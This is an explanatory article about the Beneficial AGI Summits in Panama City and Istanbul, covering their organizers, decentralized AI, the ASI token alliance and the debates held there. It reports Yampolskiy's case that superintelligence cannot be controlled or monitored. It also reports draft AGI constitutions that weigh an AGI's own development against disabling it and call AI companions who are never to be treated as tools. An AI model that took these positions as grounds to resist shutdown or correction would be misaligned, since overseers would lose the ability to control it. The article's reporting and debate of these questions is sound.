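# The Beneficial AGI Summit and Unconference, Panama City 2024 and Istanbul 2025

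## Who runs the summits and what they mean by beneficial AGI

The Beneficial AGI Summit and Unconference is a series of meetings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad, adaptable ability at about the human level rather than skill at one kind of task. It has taken place twice, in Panama City from 27 February to 1 March 2024 and in Istanbul from 21 to 23 October 2025. Each meeting combined talks, streamed free online, with an unconference, where participants propose and run the sessions. SingularityNET, which operates a blockchain marketplace for AI services, hosts the series, and its founder, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, chairs it.

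The organizers want AGI to arrive soon and to be open. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a 2026 post, Goertzel writes that people should not trust any one party, himself included, with the first human-level or superhuman machine, and that AGI should develop as Linux and the internet did. He grants that this carries risks but thinks rival proprietary projects in a geopolitical arms race are much riskier. That puts the series at odds with both the large AI companies and the critics who want those companies to slow down. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), he calls the thesis that superhuman AI would kill everyone "extremely incorrect" but agrees that the field is proceeding without adequate care.

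### Goertzel, SingularityNET and the partners

Goertzel has worked on AI for most of his life. He said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that he first tried to write AI code in 1979 or 1980 and received his doctorate in mathematics in 1989. He is often credited with the term AGI, but according to TechRadar, a group including Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss settled on it while looking for a title for a book he was editing, published in 2005. Wood and Angelica (2024) note in *From AGI to BGI* that several people had independently proposed the phrase between 1997 and 2002.

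Goertzel was previously chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the company behind the humanoid robot Sophia, and director of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020). The institute is closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would end humanity, so Goertzel knows that argument from working there.

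Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 as a market for AI services with no central operator. Developers put services on the network, and customers or other programs call them and pay in a token, a tradable unit on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers). SingularityNET's token was AGIX. Such tokens also raise money for the projects that issue them and can carry votes on how the projects run. By the time Cointelegraph published its interview with Goertzel, *‘In ‘93, it became clear to me AI should be decentralized’*, SingularityNET had also put $53 million into a modular supercomputer for AGI work.

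The Millennium Project's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference* (2023) names two organizers for Panama, SingularityNET and TrueAGI. Goertzel was chief executive of both, as BGI Summit's *Agenda* shows. TrueAGI paid for meals and coffee breaks, as did HyperCycle and SophiaVerse, two technology companies whose chief executives spoke at the summit.

The Millennium Project, a think tank for research on the future, is a more independent partner. It sponsored the Panama meeting, and its executive director, Jerome Glenn, and board member José Cordeiro sat on the organizing committee. It shares the hosts' worry about badly managed AGI but does not obviously favour the same remedy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, Glenn argues that the conditions under which AGI starts out will decide whether its more powerful successors benefit humanity,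 and that even if governments agree on good starting conditions, the world will need a global governance system to enforce them. Enforcement would give someone power over AGI, whereas SingularityNET's whole programme is meant to ensure that nobody holds that kind of power.

### A second series beside the AGI Conference

Goertzel's existing conference, the AGI Conference, has met every year since 2008 and is mainly a research meeting. Topics for its 2024 edition in Seattle included which AGI systems might be feasible in the near term, which unsolved problems stand in the way, and how to measure what AI systems can do. David Wood, who advises SingularityNET on foresight, and Angelica describe the conference's main concern as whether AGI is technically possible and which designs would achieve it. The new series was meant to address which designs would produce AGI with good outcomes. Wood and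 Angelica extend the word "architecture" to cover relationships between people as well as between pieces of software, so the subject includes laws, companies and voting rules.

The summits differ from the older AGI conference series in emphasis. SingularityNET's *AGI-26 Conference*, the notice for the 2026 edition, lists the social and ethical implications of general intelligence among the older series' aims. The summits added room for people who do not build AI, including politicians, religious groups, film-makers and ethicists.

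Goertzel announced the first summit on 25 October 2023, for "Panama City and the Internet/Metaverse". On 25 November he published "A Beneficial AGI Manifesto", which he summed up as saying that he was working to bring about beneficial general intelligence "sooner rather than later" and that the reader probably should be too. The manifesto treats speed as part of doing good, whereas many people who believe AGI could be beneficial conclude that the world should wait until it knows how to make it so.

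By December, the Millennium Project had published a more detailed plan, with themes that included a constitution and governance framework for AGI, a "global brain" collective, simulation and gaming environments, and a set of future scenarios. The organizers also promised that practical projects would follow the discussions. In his opening keynote in Panama, Goertzel borrowed Vitalik Buterin's term "d/acc", which means speeding up technology that defends and decentralizes.

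The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had already held a separate meeting called Beneficial AGI in Puerto Rico in January 2019.

### What "beneficial" adds

While planning the Panama summit, the organizers began using the term "beneficial general intelligence" (BGI) for AGI that benefits humans and other sentient beings. Wood and Angelica include among those beings any that come into existence as AGI develops, so an AI system could itself be a beneficiary.

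Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Many in the field expect it to follow AGI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value.

BGI overlaps with alignment but is not the same thing. Suppose a company builds an AGI that does exactly what its directors ask, and the directors ask it to make them rich and unremovable. The system is aligned with its owners in the narrow sense, but it fails the organizers' standard. This is why the organizers spend so much time on ownership, which many technical alignment researchers treat as outside their field. The word "good" is the weak point of the definition, which identifies who should benefit but leaves open what counts as a benefit, or who wins when the interests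 of humans and new machine minds conflict. The organizers know this, and *BGI 25*, BGI Summit's website for Istanbul, listed "evolving standards of benefit" among the topics for discussion.

Wood (2024), an insider, gave an early warning in *For Beneficial General Intelligence, good intentions aren’t enough!*, written seven weeks before the Panama summit. Wood separates the problems of BGI itself from those of the systems that come before it and the world that comes after, and considers the earlier systems the most urgent. On that view, a group could have an excellent plan for BGI and still meet disaster before building it.

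AGI is also hard to define. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel also leads, points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. If Huang and Brockman are right, a company has already settled how open and beneficial the first AGI would be, and not in the way the organizers wanted.

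### Decentralized AI and Hyperon

The organizers' answer to the ownership problem is decentralized AI, in which code, computing and governance are spread across many independent parties so that no single party controls the AI. All three layers matter because whoever controls one can often gain control of the others.

Code is the easiest to open. When the source is public, anyone can read it, copy it and continue developing it if the original developers sell out or give up. But if an open program needs a vast data centre to run, the data centre's owner still controls whether it runs. Decentralized computing is meant to solve this by splitting the work among machines with many different owners, using a blockchain to keep accounts and pay them. Goertzel lists SingularityNET, a computing network called NuNet and a blockchain called ASI:Chain as the pieces built for this purpose.

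Governance is harder, because somebody has to decide when to upgrade the system and what it may be used for. A notice for one of Goertzel's talks, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, proposes that participants govern key upgrades "on-chain", meaning through rules and votes recorded on a blockchain. It also proposes that communities have tools to audit and constrain an AGI's behaviour, and that training data reflect many sets of values. But on-chain votes are often weighted by the number of tokens a person holds, so a few rich holders can end up with the control that the design was supposed to distribute.

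Goertzel's main example of why these precautions are needed is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit that promised openness. He argues that once it added a profit-making arm, it became a commercial company beside a nonprofit with "no money and no teeth". He concludes that if one faction can capture AGI infrastructure, one very probably will. In his view, trust in founders does not survive enough pressure from investors, so the protection has to be built into the structure. In 2026 he began setting up a new organization, OpenBGI, on that principle. A foundation is to hold "irrevocable governance" over the mission and the open-source code, while a separate body, OpenBGI Labs, does business through joint ventures in fields such as medicine and robotics. After the OpenAI example, a sceptic would most want to know what legal or technical device would make the governance irrevocable, and Goertzel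 does not explain this.

The code in question is mainly Hyperon, Goertzel's open-source framework for AGI. Most leading AI companies build on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks trained on vast amounts of text that underlie ChatGPT and Claude. Goertzel thinks an LLM is a useful component but that the main structure has to be something else. Hyperon is built around the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as a network of labelled items and labelled links. It can hold and connect sentences, logical rules and measurements. Programs written in a special language, MeTTa, work on this store. One draws conclusions using logic that allows for degrees of certainty, another allocates computing time among tasks, and others use evolutionary learning, which varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Neural networks also connect to the store. Goertzel's team has put parts of Hyperon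 into an LLM-based agent, OmegaClaw, to give it long-term memory and symbolic reasoning.

Goertzel's case for Hyperon relies on the claim that LLMs are nearing their limits. He writes that ten times the computing power now produces only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks, and little of the generalization that AGI researchers care about. Results from 2026 count against this claim. The AGI Society's own report gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. Goertzel's post offers no comparable score for Hyperon. His argument about ownership doesn't depend on LLMs stalling, and would, if anything, be more pressing if the big companies' method worked.

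### The alliance and its token

In March 2024, the month the Panama summit closed, SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two other blockchain AI projects, Fetch.ai, which builds software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a market for data. The three proposed to merge their cryptocurrencies. The organizations stayed separate, according to the alliance's *Leadership and Governance*, with Goertzel as the alliance's chief executive and Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as its chairman.

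ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* gives the terms. Fetch.ai's token, FET, would be renamed ASI, with a total supply of about 2.63 billion. Holders of SingularityNET's AGIX would get 0.433350 ASI for each token, and holders of Ocean's OCEAN would get almost the same rate. At 26 March 2024 prices, the combined tokens had a fully diluted value (the price multiplied by the total planned supply) of $7.6 billion.

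The merger was only partly completed. In the first phase, which CoinDesk dates to 1 July 2024, AGIX and OCEAN began converting into FET. The ASI token was to follow in a second phase. CUDOS, a cloud-computing company, joined later that year. In October 2025, the month of the Istanbul summit, Ocean withdrew, as reported in The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. According to Forkast, Ocean says that Fetch.ai pressed it to convert all the OCEAN in a community treasury into FET, and that it refused because the treasury belonged to an independent third party. Ocean also criticized the alliance's governance as slow and focused more on show than on products. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute Ocean's account. Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* also mentions litigation and lists the current members as Fetch.ai, SingularityNET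 and CUDOS. The failure of the three founding members to agree is awkward for a movement that proposes to govern AGI by agreement among independent parties.

The token still trades as FET. InsideBitcoins' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) Price, Chart & Market Cap* lists its price on 27 November 2026 as $0.1251, 96.4% below its peak of $3.45. The coins in circulation were worth $289.6 million. All 2.71 billion coins issued so far were worth about $340 million, less than a twentieth of the sum in the 2024 announcement.

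The organizers have a financial interest in what the summits promote. SingularityNET hosts the meetings and belongs to an alliance whose token gains value if more people come to believe in decentralized AI, and Goertzel is chief executive of both. The official agenda for the Panama meeting promised "innovative product unveilings", and companies from the hosts' own circle paid for much of the hospitality, though Wood and Angelica praised the meeting for its lack of salespeople. The financial interest is a reason to check the organizers' claims about their own technology with particular care. It explains Goertzel's views less well, because by his account they go back to 1993, long before the token existed.

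## Panama City, 2024: the programme, the debates and the unconference

The Panama meeting ran for four days at the Hilton in Panama City, with talks and panels on 27 and 28 February and the unconference on 29 February and 1 March. On the summit's 2025 website, the organizers report 52 speakers, 24 sessions and 1,149 registrations. They say 175 people attended in person and 970 online, but don't account for the other four registrations. In one place they say the 175 came from 22 countries, and in another they say the whole audience did.

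The stream was free, so online registrations are weak evidence of how many people watched. The in-person figure of 175 is a better guide to the size of the meeting, which was small. If all 52 speakers travelled to Panama, they made up about 30% of the people there.

### Who spoke

The main source on the talks is David Wood, SingularityNET's foresight adviser, who also appeared on the programme in a conversation with Max More about transhumanism. Wood and Angelica published their account on 4 March, three days after the meeting closed. It is friendly but records a good deal of disagreement. Other attendees left less of a record. Koetsier interviewed one of the speakers after the meeting in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an episode of the podcast TechFirst. Calum Chace, who presents the podcast London Futurists with Wood, also attended.

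The meeting departed from its published agenda. Wood and Angelica describe a panel, not listed on the agenda, on whether utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics are good starting points for coping with AGI. The panellists, who included the AI researcher Joscha Bach and Marta Lenartowicz, reached no firm conclusions. Wood and Angelica also call Goertzel's talk the "opening keynote", but the agenda listed him for welcome remarks and George Gilder, an investor and author, for the opening keynote.

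Sources other than the agenda confirm that some of the better-known speakers took part. Wood and Angelica report that James Barrat, whose book *Our Final Invention* warns about the dangers of AI, was on a panel about AGI's social and economic effects with Chace and the sociologist James Hughes. The panellists agreed that the effects would be large but agreed less about how to manage them. The science-fiction writer David Brin mentions on his blog that he spoke in Panama about clichés in how people imagine AI (Brin, 2024). The economist Robin Hanson was due to talk on "The Economics of the Singularity", but the agenda is the only source that places him there. The agenda also lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. The only other evidence that he attended is a passing remark by Daniel Faggella, a speaker who told Koetsier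 in an interview that he had "probably" seen Yampolskiy at the event.

The programme gave consciousness researchers more room than most AI conferences would. Jeffery Martin, an author who studies states that religious traditions call enlightened or non-dual, warned that too narrow a definition of consciousness could mislead anyone looking for it in advanced AI. One panel discussed advancing human consciousness and ethics before human-level AGI arrives. The agenda also included yoga, tai chi and a closing party with a singing robot called Desdemona.

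The agenda listed nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, although the Millennium Project's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference* (2023) gave the objective as bringing together "the leading voices in AI". Participants told Wood that the low corporate presence helped them talk freely. It also meant that nobody on stage could answer for the companies whose conduct most worried the organizers.

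The panel on decentralized technology, the hosts' own remedy, also looked likely to be sympathetic. Its moderator was from SingularityNET, and four of its five planned members came from SingularityNET, the computing network NuNet, or the sponsors HyperCycle and SophiaVerse.

### Goertzel's plan and the two meanings of "d"

Goertzel built his keynote around a working document, "BGI: Principles & Practices". Its opening lines present a core of principles and practices that the drafters consider "likely helpful and possibly critical" for steering AGI in a good direction. The document is voluntary guidance for people who already share that aim.

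Under the plan Goertzel drew from it, researchers should move faster towards BGI because the expected benefits are so large, while taking "decisive and imaginative measures" against the ways AGI could go wrong. They should also decentralize the processes from which AGI emerges. He argued that a closed group tends to think narrowly, and that decentralizing would guard against autocratic and oligopolistic control, which would include control by a single government or a handful of companies.

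The "d" in d/acc stands for both "defend" and "decentralize". Buterin wanted to speed up protective technologies, whereas Goertzel wants to speed up AGI, which people may need protection from, and build that protection alongside it.

Decentralization and defence can support each other. If many independent groups can inspect an AGI's code, one of them may find a dangerous flaw that the developer missed or hid. The two can also conflict. If someone retrained an open AGI to design pathogens, defence would require somebody with the power to shut down every copy, which decentralization rules out. Goertzel's formula does not settle which should take priority. Wood and Angelica write that both words were popular throughout the meeting and that there was "wide uncertainty about what they implied".

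### Races and incentives

In a talk billed as "Life after Moloch: Will decentralization save the day?", Mihaela Ulieru, SingularityNET's Chief AI Alchemist, asked whether decentralization would help with the race to build AGI. Moloch is a biblical god associated with child sacrifice, and writers on coordination use the name for contests in which every competitor gives up something valuable to keep pace.

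AI development can fit that pattern. Two laboratories might both like to spend a year on safety tests, but if only one does, it loses its customers. Each therefore skips the tests, and both like the result less than if they had both waited. Neither has to be reckless or greedy for this to happen. Ulieru's summary was "It's all about the incentives, stupid!" On that view, urging developers to be responsible does little good while the rewards still go to whoever is fastest.

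It is harder to say whether decentralization changes the rewards. If the code is public and many people share the profits, coming first is worth less, which should make the race less intense. But public code also lets more groups join the race, and a few hundred developers will find it harder to agree on a pause than five would. Janet Adams, SingularityNET's chief operating officer, reviewed laws around the world against biased, faulty or destructive AI. Wood and Angelica took from her talk that these laws had achieved little of value so far, which gave little reason to expect governments to solve the problem for the developers.

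Brin was less hostile to competition than Ulieru. On his blog that August, he described his own proposal as "rule-moderated and incentivized competition". Both put incentives at the centre, but Brin's approach keeps competition and relies on rules to make it useful, so it needs a referee who can enforce them.

### Sandberg's second-order alignment problem

Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked what would happen if alignment succeeded. In his abstract on the BGI Summit agenda, he starts from the idea that law is a kind of thinking people do outside their own heads. A legal system solves coordination problems that no individual could solve alone, and Sandberg calls it a sort of "AI" that runs on human minds and pieces of paper. Markets are another example. Both depend on human autonomy. Prices carry information because buyers and sellers make their own choices, and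 courts work because people bring, argue and decide cases.

Software can take over parts of this work. It would begin with simple decisions and routine processing, and might eventually coordinate society far better than people can. Sandberg thinks it would be rational to hand over more and more, because each step brings more peace or prosperity. By the end, though, the institutions no longer need people to choose anything, and human autonomy may even make the results worse. He calls this a "second order" problem because it arises after the ordinary alignment problem has a good solution.

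In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a later talk for the Foresight Institute, Sandberg describes autonomy as moving from essential to optional for producing material welfare. He asks whether people can have the benefits of much better coordination and still keep "a liveable niche for humanity".

One reply is that people value freedom for more than what it produces. Many countries keep juries although a judge sitting alone would be quicker, and they could likewise keep human choice where it is less efficient. This works only as long as whoever runs the system is willing to accept the inefficiency. Sandberg argues that freedom used to have a firmer basis than goodwill, because society could not function without it.

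The argument is awkward for the organizers because their remedy doesn't address the problem it raises. A thousand independent AI systems with open code and no common owner could coordinate so well that human decisions became unnecessary. Sandberg did not claim to have a solution. He invited the audience to discuss how to design for the problem in advance. In Panama, according to Wood and Angelica, he stressed how much society's wellbeing depends on legal and other institutions and considered how they might evolve.

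### A constitution for AGI

Anneloes Smitsman, chief executive of EARTHwise Ventures, reported on an attempt to design such an institution, a "Constitution for guiding Artificial General Intelligence". It opened with a promise by the signatories, as "future ancestors", to govern AGI jointly for long-term collective wellbeing. The questions she set for her session included whether a global constitution could steer AGI at all and how to keep a decentralized system of government coherent. She planned to begin drafting with participants during the unconference.

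*Participatory Framework for Creating a Global AGI Constitution*, by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, develops the idea much more fully, and its preamble is close in wording to the Panama promise. Under the framework, AGI is a global commons that belongs to everyone. A Global Governance Council, advised by an Ethics Council, would oversee AGI's development. The Governance Council could intervene if an AGI posed a clear and imminent threat to public safety or critical infrastructure, or intentionally violated human rights. An emergency intervention would need "multi-signature" approval, meaning several authorized people must each sign with their own digital key.

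Below the councils, much of the decision-making would happen on blockchains. Voting would use tokens, with safeguards against domination by the rich. One is quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes costs *n*² tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens could cast 100 votes, while a hundred people with 100 tokens each could cast 1,000 votes between them. But the rich holder could also get 1,000 votes by splitting the tokens equally among 100 false accounts. Quadratic voting therefore requires reliable identity checks. Smitsman and colleagues include a protocol for these, along with reputation scores based on members' conduct and caps on voting tokens.

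The design brings back some of the central power that Goertzel's keynote warned about. A council that can stop an AGI would be worth taking over, and Smitsman and colleagues list among their open questions how to keep the constitution from becoming "a doorway for abuse of power". They also leave open whether it would need a formal vote or only signatures of support, which affects whom it would bind. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically, can raise an alarm or withhold a payment from a member. It cannot constrain a company that never joined and runs its own data centre. To deal with such companies, the drafters look to existing bodies such as the United Nations and the International Court of Justice.

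They are also unusually concerned for the AGI. If an AI system shows signs of sentience, they want people to act as its parents in safe "nurseries" and to respect any rights it may have. Overseers would weigh the risks of disabling a potentially harmful superintelligence against the risks of letting a new intelligence evolve before deciding whether to disable it. They also ask whether aligning AGI with human values is the right goal, since it could stop the system from finding better ways to support the planet.

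A separate draft constitution by Lenartowicz and others takes a similar position. The passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Beneficial General Intelligence* describes new intelligent beings as humanity's "companions and allies". It says they should be free to develop in their own way and that people should never treat them merely as tools. Both documents will alarm anyone who thinks the first priority of AGI governance is to make sure people can shut an AGI down.

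### Faggella's matrix

Disagreements like that one go deeper than policy, because the people involved want different futures. Daniel Faggella, founder of the market-research firm Emerj, offered a way of sorting them out in a talk of about fifteen minutes. His Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix is a grid of nine squares. One axis shows what a person wants:

- **Preservation:** nobody should create anything that comes close to going beyond humanity, whether by AI or by brain implants.
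- **Progression:** people may enhance themselves and build strong AI, mostly as a tool, as long as humanity stays at the centre.
- **Ascension:** intelligence should go on developing beyond humans, as it developed beyond fish.

The other axis shows how the person wants to get there. "Controlled" means strict national and international rules, with a risk of authoritarianism. "Collaborative" means treaties and shared institutions, roughly as today. "Open" means no regulation and open source throughout. In the interview with Koetsier, Faggella placed himself and two well-known researchers on the grid, and Koetsier suggested an occupant for one corner.

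| | Preservation | Progression | Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controlled** | Roman Yampolskiy, on the border with progression | | |
| **Collaborative** | | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Faggella |
| **Open** | | | The world of cyberpunk fiction |

Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, is an example of how people can change their minds about AI risk. Faggella recalls that eight or nine years earlier Bengio had dismissed the risk in a poll. Bengio later explained to him that the systems of the time were so limited that he could not imagine them becoming dangerous, and that he had resisted the thought that his life's work might help to end humanity. Bengio still leans towards openness in technology generally but now thinks that powerful AI needs coordination.

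Faggella and Yampolskiy, who are friends, disagree about what has value. By Faggella's account, Yampolskiy thinks a future full of magnificent non-human minds would have no value if humans were gone. Faggella hopes humanity will eventually produce a "worthy successor", but he doesn't expect one to simply emerge from an arms race, so he favours coordination for now. Two people can both want to slow down while hoping for opposite outcomes. This difference is lost on a single scale from "accelerationist" to "doomer", which is why Faggella wants people to use the matrix to ask each other for their reasons. He warns against treating a square on it as a permanent identity.

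The organizers' position fits Faggella's matrix poorly. They reject control by governments or companies but want communities to audit and constrain AGI, so they are not "open" in his sense of having no rules. The matrix has no row for rules that participants make and enforce themselves. It also leaves out whether control is feasible. Koetsier sympathized with people in the strictest corner but thought control was already impossible because so much open-source AI was in circulation.

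### From working groups to unconference

Both summit days ended with working groups, scheduled for two hours on the first afternoon and seventy minutes on the second. Participants chose a topic and joined a small group with a facilitator and three prepared questions. On the third morning the groups were to present their findings on stage and take questions. More groups followed, along with a "fishbowl", a format in which a few people talk in the middle while the rest listen and can take a turn.

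Wood and Angelica report that the groups were very popular and gave people enough time to raise, criticize and rebuild ideas. The unconference sessions grew out of these groups with little central direction and "drew and kept sizable audiences". Participants repeatedly told Wood how much they valued the quality and variety of the other attendees. At the end, many asked for a way to continue the conversations without waiting a year for the next summit.

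After the Istanbul meeting, Wood wrote in Mindplex's *Five of the Best* (2025) that attendees still widely agreed the Panama unconference had been "truly memorable". He attributed this partly to its lasting two full days, though according to the agenda the second day was mostly limited to the morning, with a workshop, conclusions and a farewell barbecue at 12:30.

SingularityNET's own assessment that summer was more mixed. Baruo (2024), in *Advancing AI Governance*, summarizes a post in which the company praised the diversity of the meeting and described the participants as aware of AGI's risks without being overly obsessed with them. The company also conceded a lack of synthesis between the discussions of consciousness, democratic and decentralized societies, and AGI design. This was a substantial admission, since the organizers had started the series to bring the human and technical sides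 of AGI together. According to Baruo, they called for society to put more energy into connecting these fields and were forming a BGI Collective to continue the work and help organize the next summit.

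## Istanbul, 2025: the programme, the dissenters and the follow-up

After Panama, SingularityNET formed the BGI Collective to keep the discussions going between summits. By February 2025 SingularityNET was also offering grants through a programme called BGI Nexus, whose rules referred applicants to the Collective's website for its aims. According to SingularityNET's *Rules & Guidelines*, the first round offered $500,000 in tokens, with at most $50,000 per project. Applicants had to build AI for a social or environmental purpose or help prevent harm from AGI, and they had to include a safety plan.

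### How BGI Nexus chose its grants

Volunteers from the BGI community first checked that each proposal fitted the theme and was safe and ethical, then scored it out of ten for impact and for innovation. Proposals that scored seven or more went to technical reviewers, who decided whether the project was feasible and the team capable. A rejected team had 48 hours to appeal. If it did, two new reviewers would join the original one, and the three would decide by majority.

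Twenty-five proposals were eligible for the public vote. BGI Nexus showed each voter eight pairs of proposals and asked which proposal in each pair made better use of the money. It chose this method because comparing two proposals is easier than ranking a long list.

Twenty-five proposals make 300 possible pairs, so one voter judged fewer than 3% of them. The ranking therefore had to combine many people's choices. If 100 people voted, they would make 800 choices, and the average proposal would appear 64 times.

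BGI Nexus did not publish its formula for turning those choices into a ranking. The simplest method is to count the share of contests each proposal won, but a mediocre proposal could do well by meeting weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard remedy, gives every proposal *i* a strength *s*ᵢ and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices, which accounts for the quality of each proposal's opponents.

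The community vote made up 60% of the final score and the reviewers' marks 40%. The vote was held on an ordinary polling website, not a blockchain, and every voter got the same eight choices however many tokens they held. This prevented large token holders from outvoting everyone else, though a person with several accounts might still have voted several times.

Winning teams took on some financial risk. SingularityNET paid for each stage of work only after approving it, so a team had to fund the first stage itself. SingularityNET also would not value a token at less than $0.20 when calculating these payments. At FET's November 2026 price of $0.1251, a team owed $10,000 and paid in FET would receive 50,000 tokens worth $6,255. SingularityNET promised to discuss next steps with any team affected by the $0.20 minimum.

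SingularityNET planned to announce the winners in the week of 21 April 2025. No list of them is readily available, so it is hard to say what they achieved with the money. When he closed the Istanbul summit that October, Goertzel praised the programme and various projects it was funding.

### A later date and a mixed programme

SingularityNET originally planned the second summit for 26–28 May 2025, according to a notice reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, but it took place from 21 to 23 October at the Swissôtel The Bosphorus in Istanbul. The reason for the move is unclear. SingularityNET's registration page, *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference 2025*, lists 228 people who "went". This figure does not separate in-person from online attendance, so it cannot be used to tell whether the meeting had grown since Panama.

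The advertised speakers included the ethicist Wendell Wallach, the data scientist Renée Cummings and David Hanson of Hanson Robotics. One version of the BGI Summit website, but not another, also listed Trent McConaghy, a co-founder of Ocean Protocol, which left the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance that month.

Most of what is known about the talks comes from two accounts in Mindplex, a magazine that began as a SingularityNET project. David Wood, who attended, wrote one. An enthusiast who watched online and closely followed only the sessions that seemed interesting wrote the other, *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025).

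Much of the programme was optimistic and transhumanist. Goertzel opened by arguing that decentralized development of AGI could ease international tensions. José Cordeiro of the Millennium Project, who said he feared human stupidity more than AI, predicted that people could become immortal by 2045. In one of his scenarios, a robot serving as Japan's prime minister prevented a nuclear war between North and South Korea. Other speakers discussed whether people would extend their lives through medicine, mind uploading, or both.

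### Proactionary against precautionary

Mihaela Ulieru moderated a debate on how much caution AGI requires. Goertzel and Max More defended a "proactionary" approach, while Wood and Gregory Stock defended a precautionary one.

The precautionary principle says that when an activity could do serious harm, people should restrict it before they have proof that it will. Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a reply. Under his principle, people should also count the harm done by blocking a technology, and should learn by trying things and correcting mistakes. For most technologies the two can be combined. Regulators can have a new drug tested on a few people first, for example, and stop the trial if it does harm. AGI is harder because the first serious mistake might leave nobody able to learn from it or correct it. Trial and error is a sensible policy only if people could still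 correct that mistake, in which case delay would lose lives that the technology might have saved.

The debate covered a narrower range of opinion than its labels suggest. Goertzel remarked that neither Wood nor Stock was really a "doomer", and Stock's talk two days later supported this. Stock called Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone will die a way of avoiding the subject, and argued that AI and humanity will depend on each other, so AI will not destroy humanity. On extinction, Stock was closer to Goertzel than to the speaker who made the strongest case for restraint. Stock was more worried about people using AI to control other people, and about children losing some of their individuality as they grow up relying on it.

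### Yampolskiy's case

Roman Yampolskiy had planned to make that case in person, but technical faults grounded two flights in a row. He spoke by Zoom instead, after half an hour of connection problems, and asked why anyone who had just watched them expected to control a superintelligence.

He made three claims about advanced AI. The first is that people cannot fully explain it. A large model's output depends on billions of numbers, so a complete explanation would be too long for anyone to follow and a short one would leave things out. The second is that people cannot predict it. Anyone who could foresee every move of a champion chess program could play as well as the program. This claim has a limit, since a spectator who can't foresee the moves can still be fairly sure who will win. Similarly, knowing what a superintelligence wanted would tell people something about the outcome, even if they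 couldn't predict the steps leading to it.

The third claim, that people cannot control it, relies partly on the other two. Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee that an agent that rewrites itself will operate without errors, and that even monitoring AI seems to exceed human understanding. He added that surveys suggest only about a third of experts think control is possible.

Lack of a guarantee doesn't make disaster likely, and a critic can point out that people fly even though nobody guarantees aeroplanes. But a crash kills the people on one aeroplane, while a single failure by a superintelligence might be final, and the system would have to stay safe for as long as it ran. If the chance of a fatal failure were one in a million each day and never changed, the chance of at least one over a thousand years would be about 31%. The calculation shows why Yampolskiy sets such a high standard.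 It doesn't establish the real daily risk, which might fall as people, or their AI systems, got better at safety work.

In the panel that followed, one panellist suggested giving AI the objective of serving humanity, and another asked why companies don't build critical thinking into their systems. Wood was scathing about both replies in Mindplex. He pointed out that nobody knows how to put such an objective into the kinds of AI that now dominate, and that companies, including SingularityNET, already work hard on reasoning. Better reasoning also would not settle what goals the AI pursued. Wood could excuse one ill-informed panellist, but he wrote that when a whole panel lacks the same knowledge, the conversation is "a big missed opportunity".

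### The Statement on Superintelligence

Yampolskiy also cited a new petition, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October, the day he spoke. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did public figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

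The ban is formally a delay, since it would end once both conditions were met. If Yampolskiy is right that control is impossible, the first condition can never be met and the ban is permanent. A signatory who expects researchers to solve the control problem would be agreeing to a much milder restriction. The text makes no exception for open or decentralized projects, so it would stop both SingularityNET and OpenAI from building superintelligence.

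The online reviewer for Mindplex was "very much against" the statement and thought creating superintelligent "mind children" was humanity's cosmic duty. The reviewer admitted to paying little attention to alignment, and wondered whether that was naive.

### Controlling the developers first

Wood accepted much of Yampolskiy's argument but thought humanity could more easily control developers before they create an AGI than control an AGI that already exists.

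Yampolskiy objected in his talk that laws against computer viruses haven't stopped people from writing them. Wood answers that governments never tried very hard. Malware often depends on "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and security agencies have tolerated some of these because they help with surveillance. But if governments left dangerous flaws open because they were useful, they may leave dangerous AI projects running for the same reason. Training a leading model does need large data centres, though, which are harder to hide than a virus writer's laptop.

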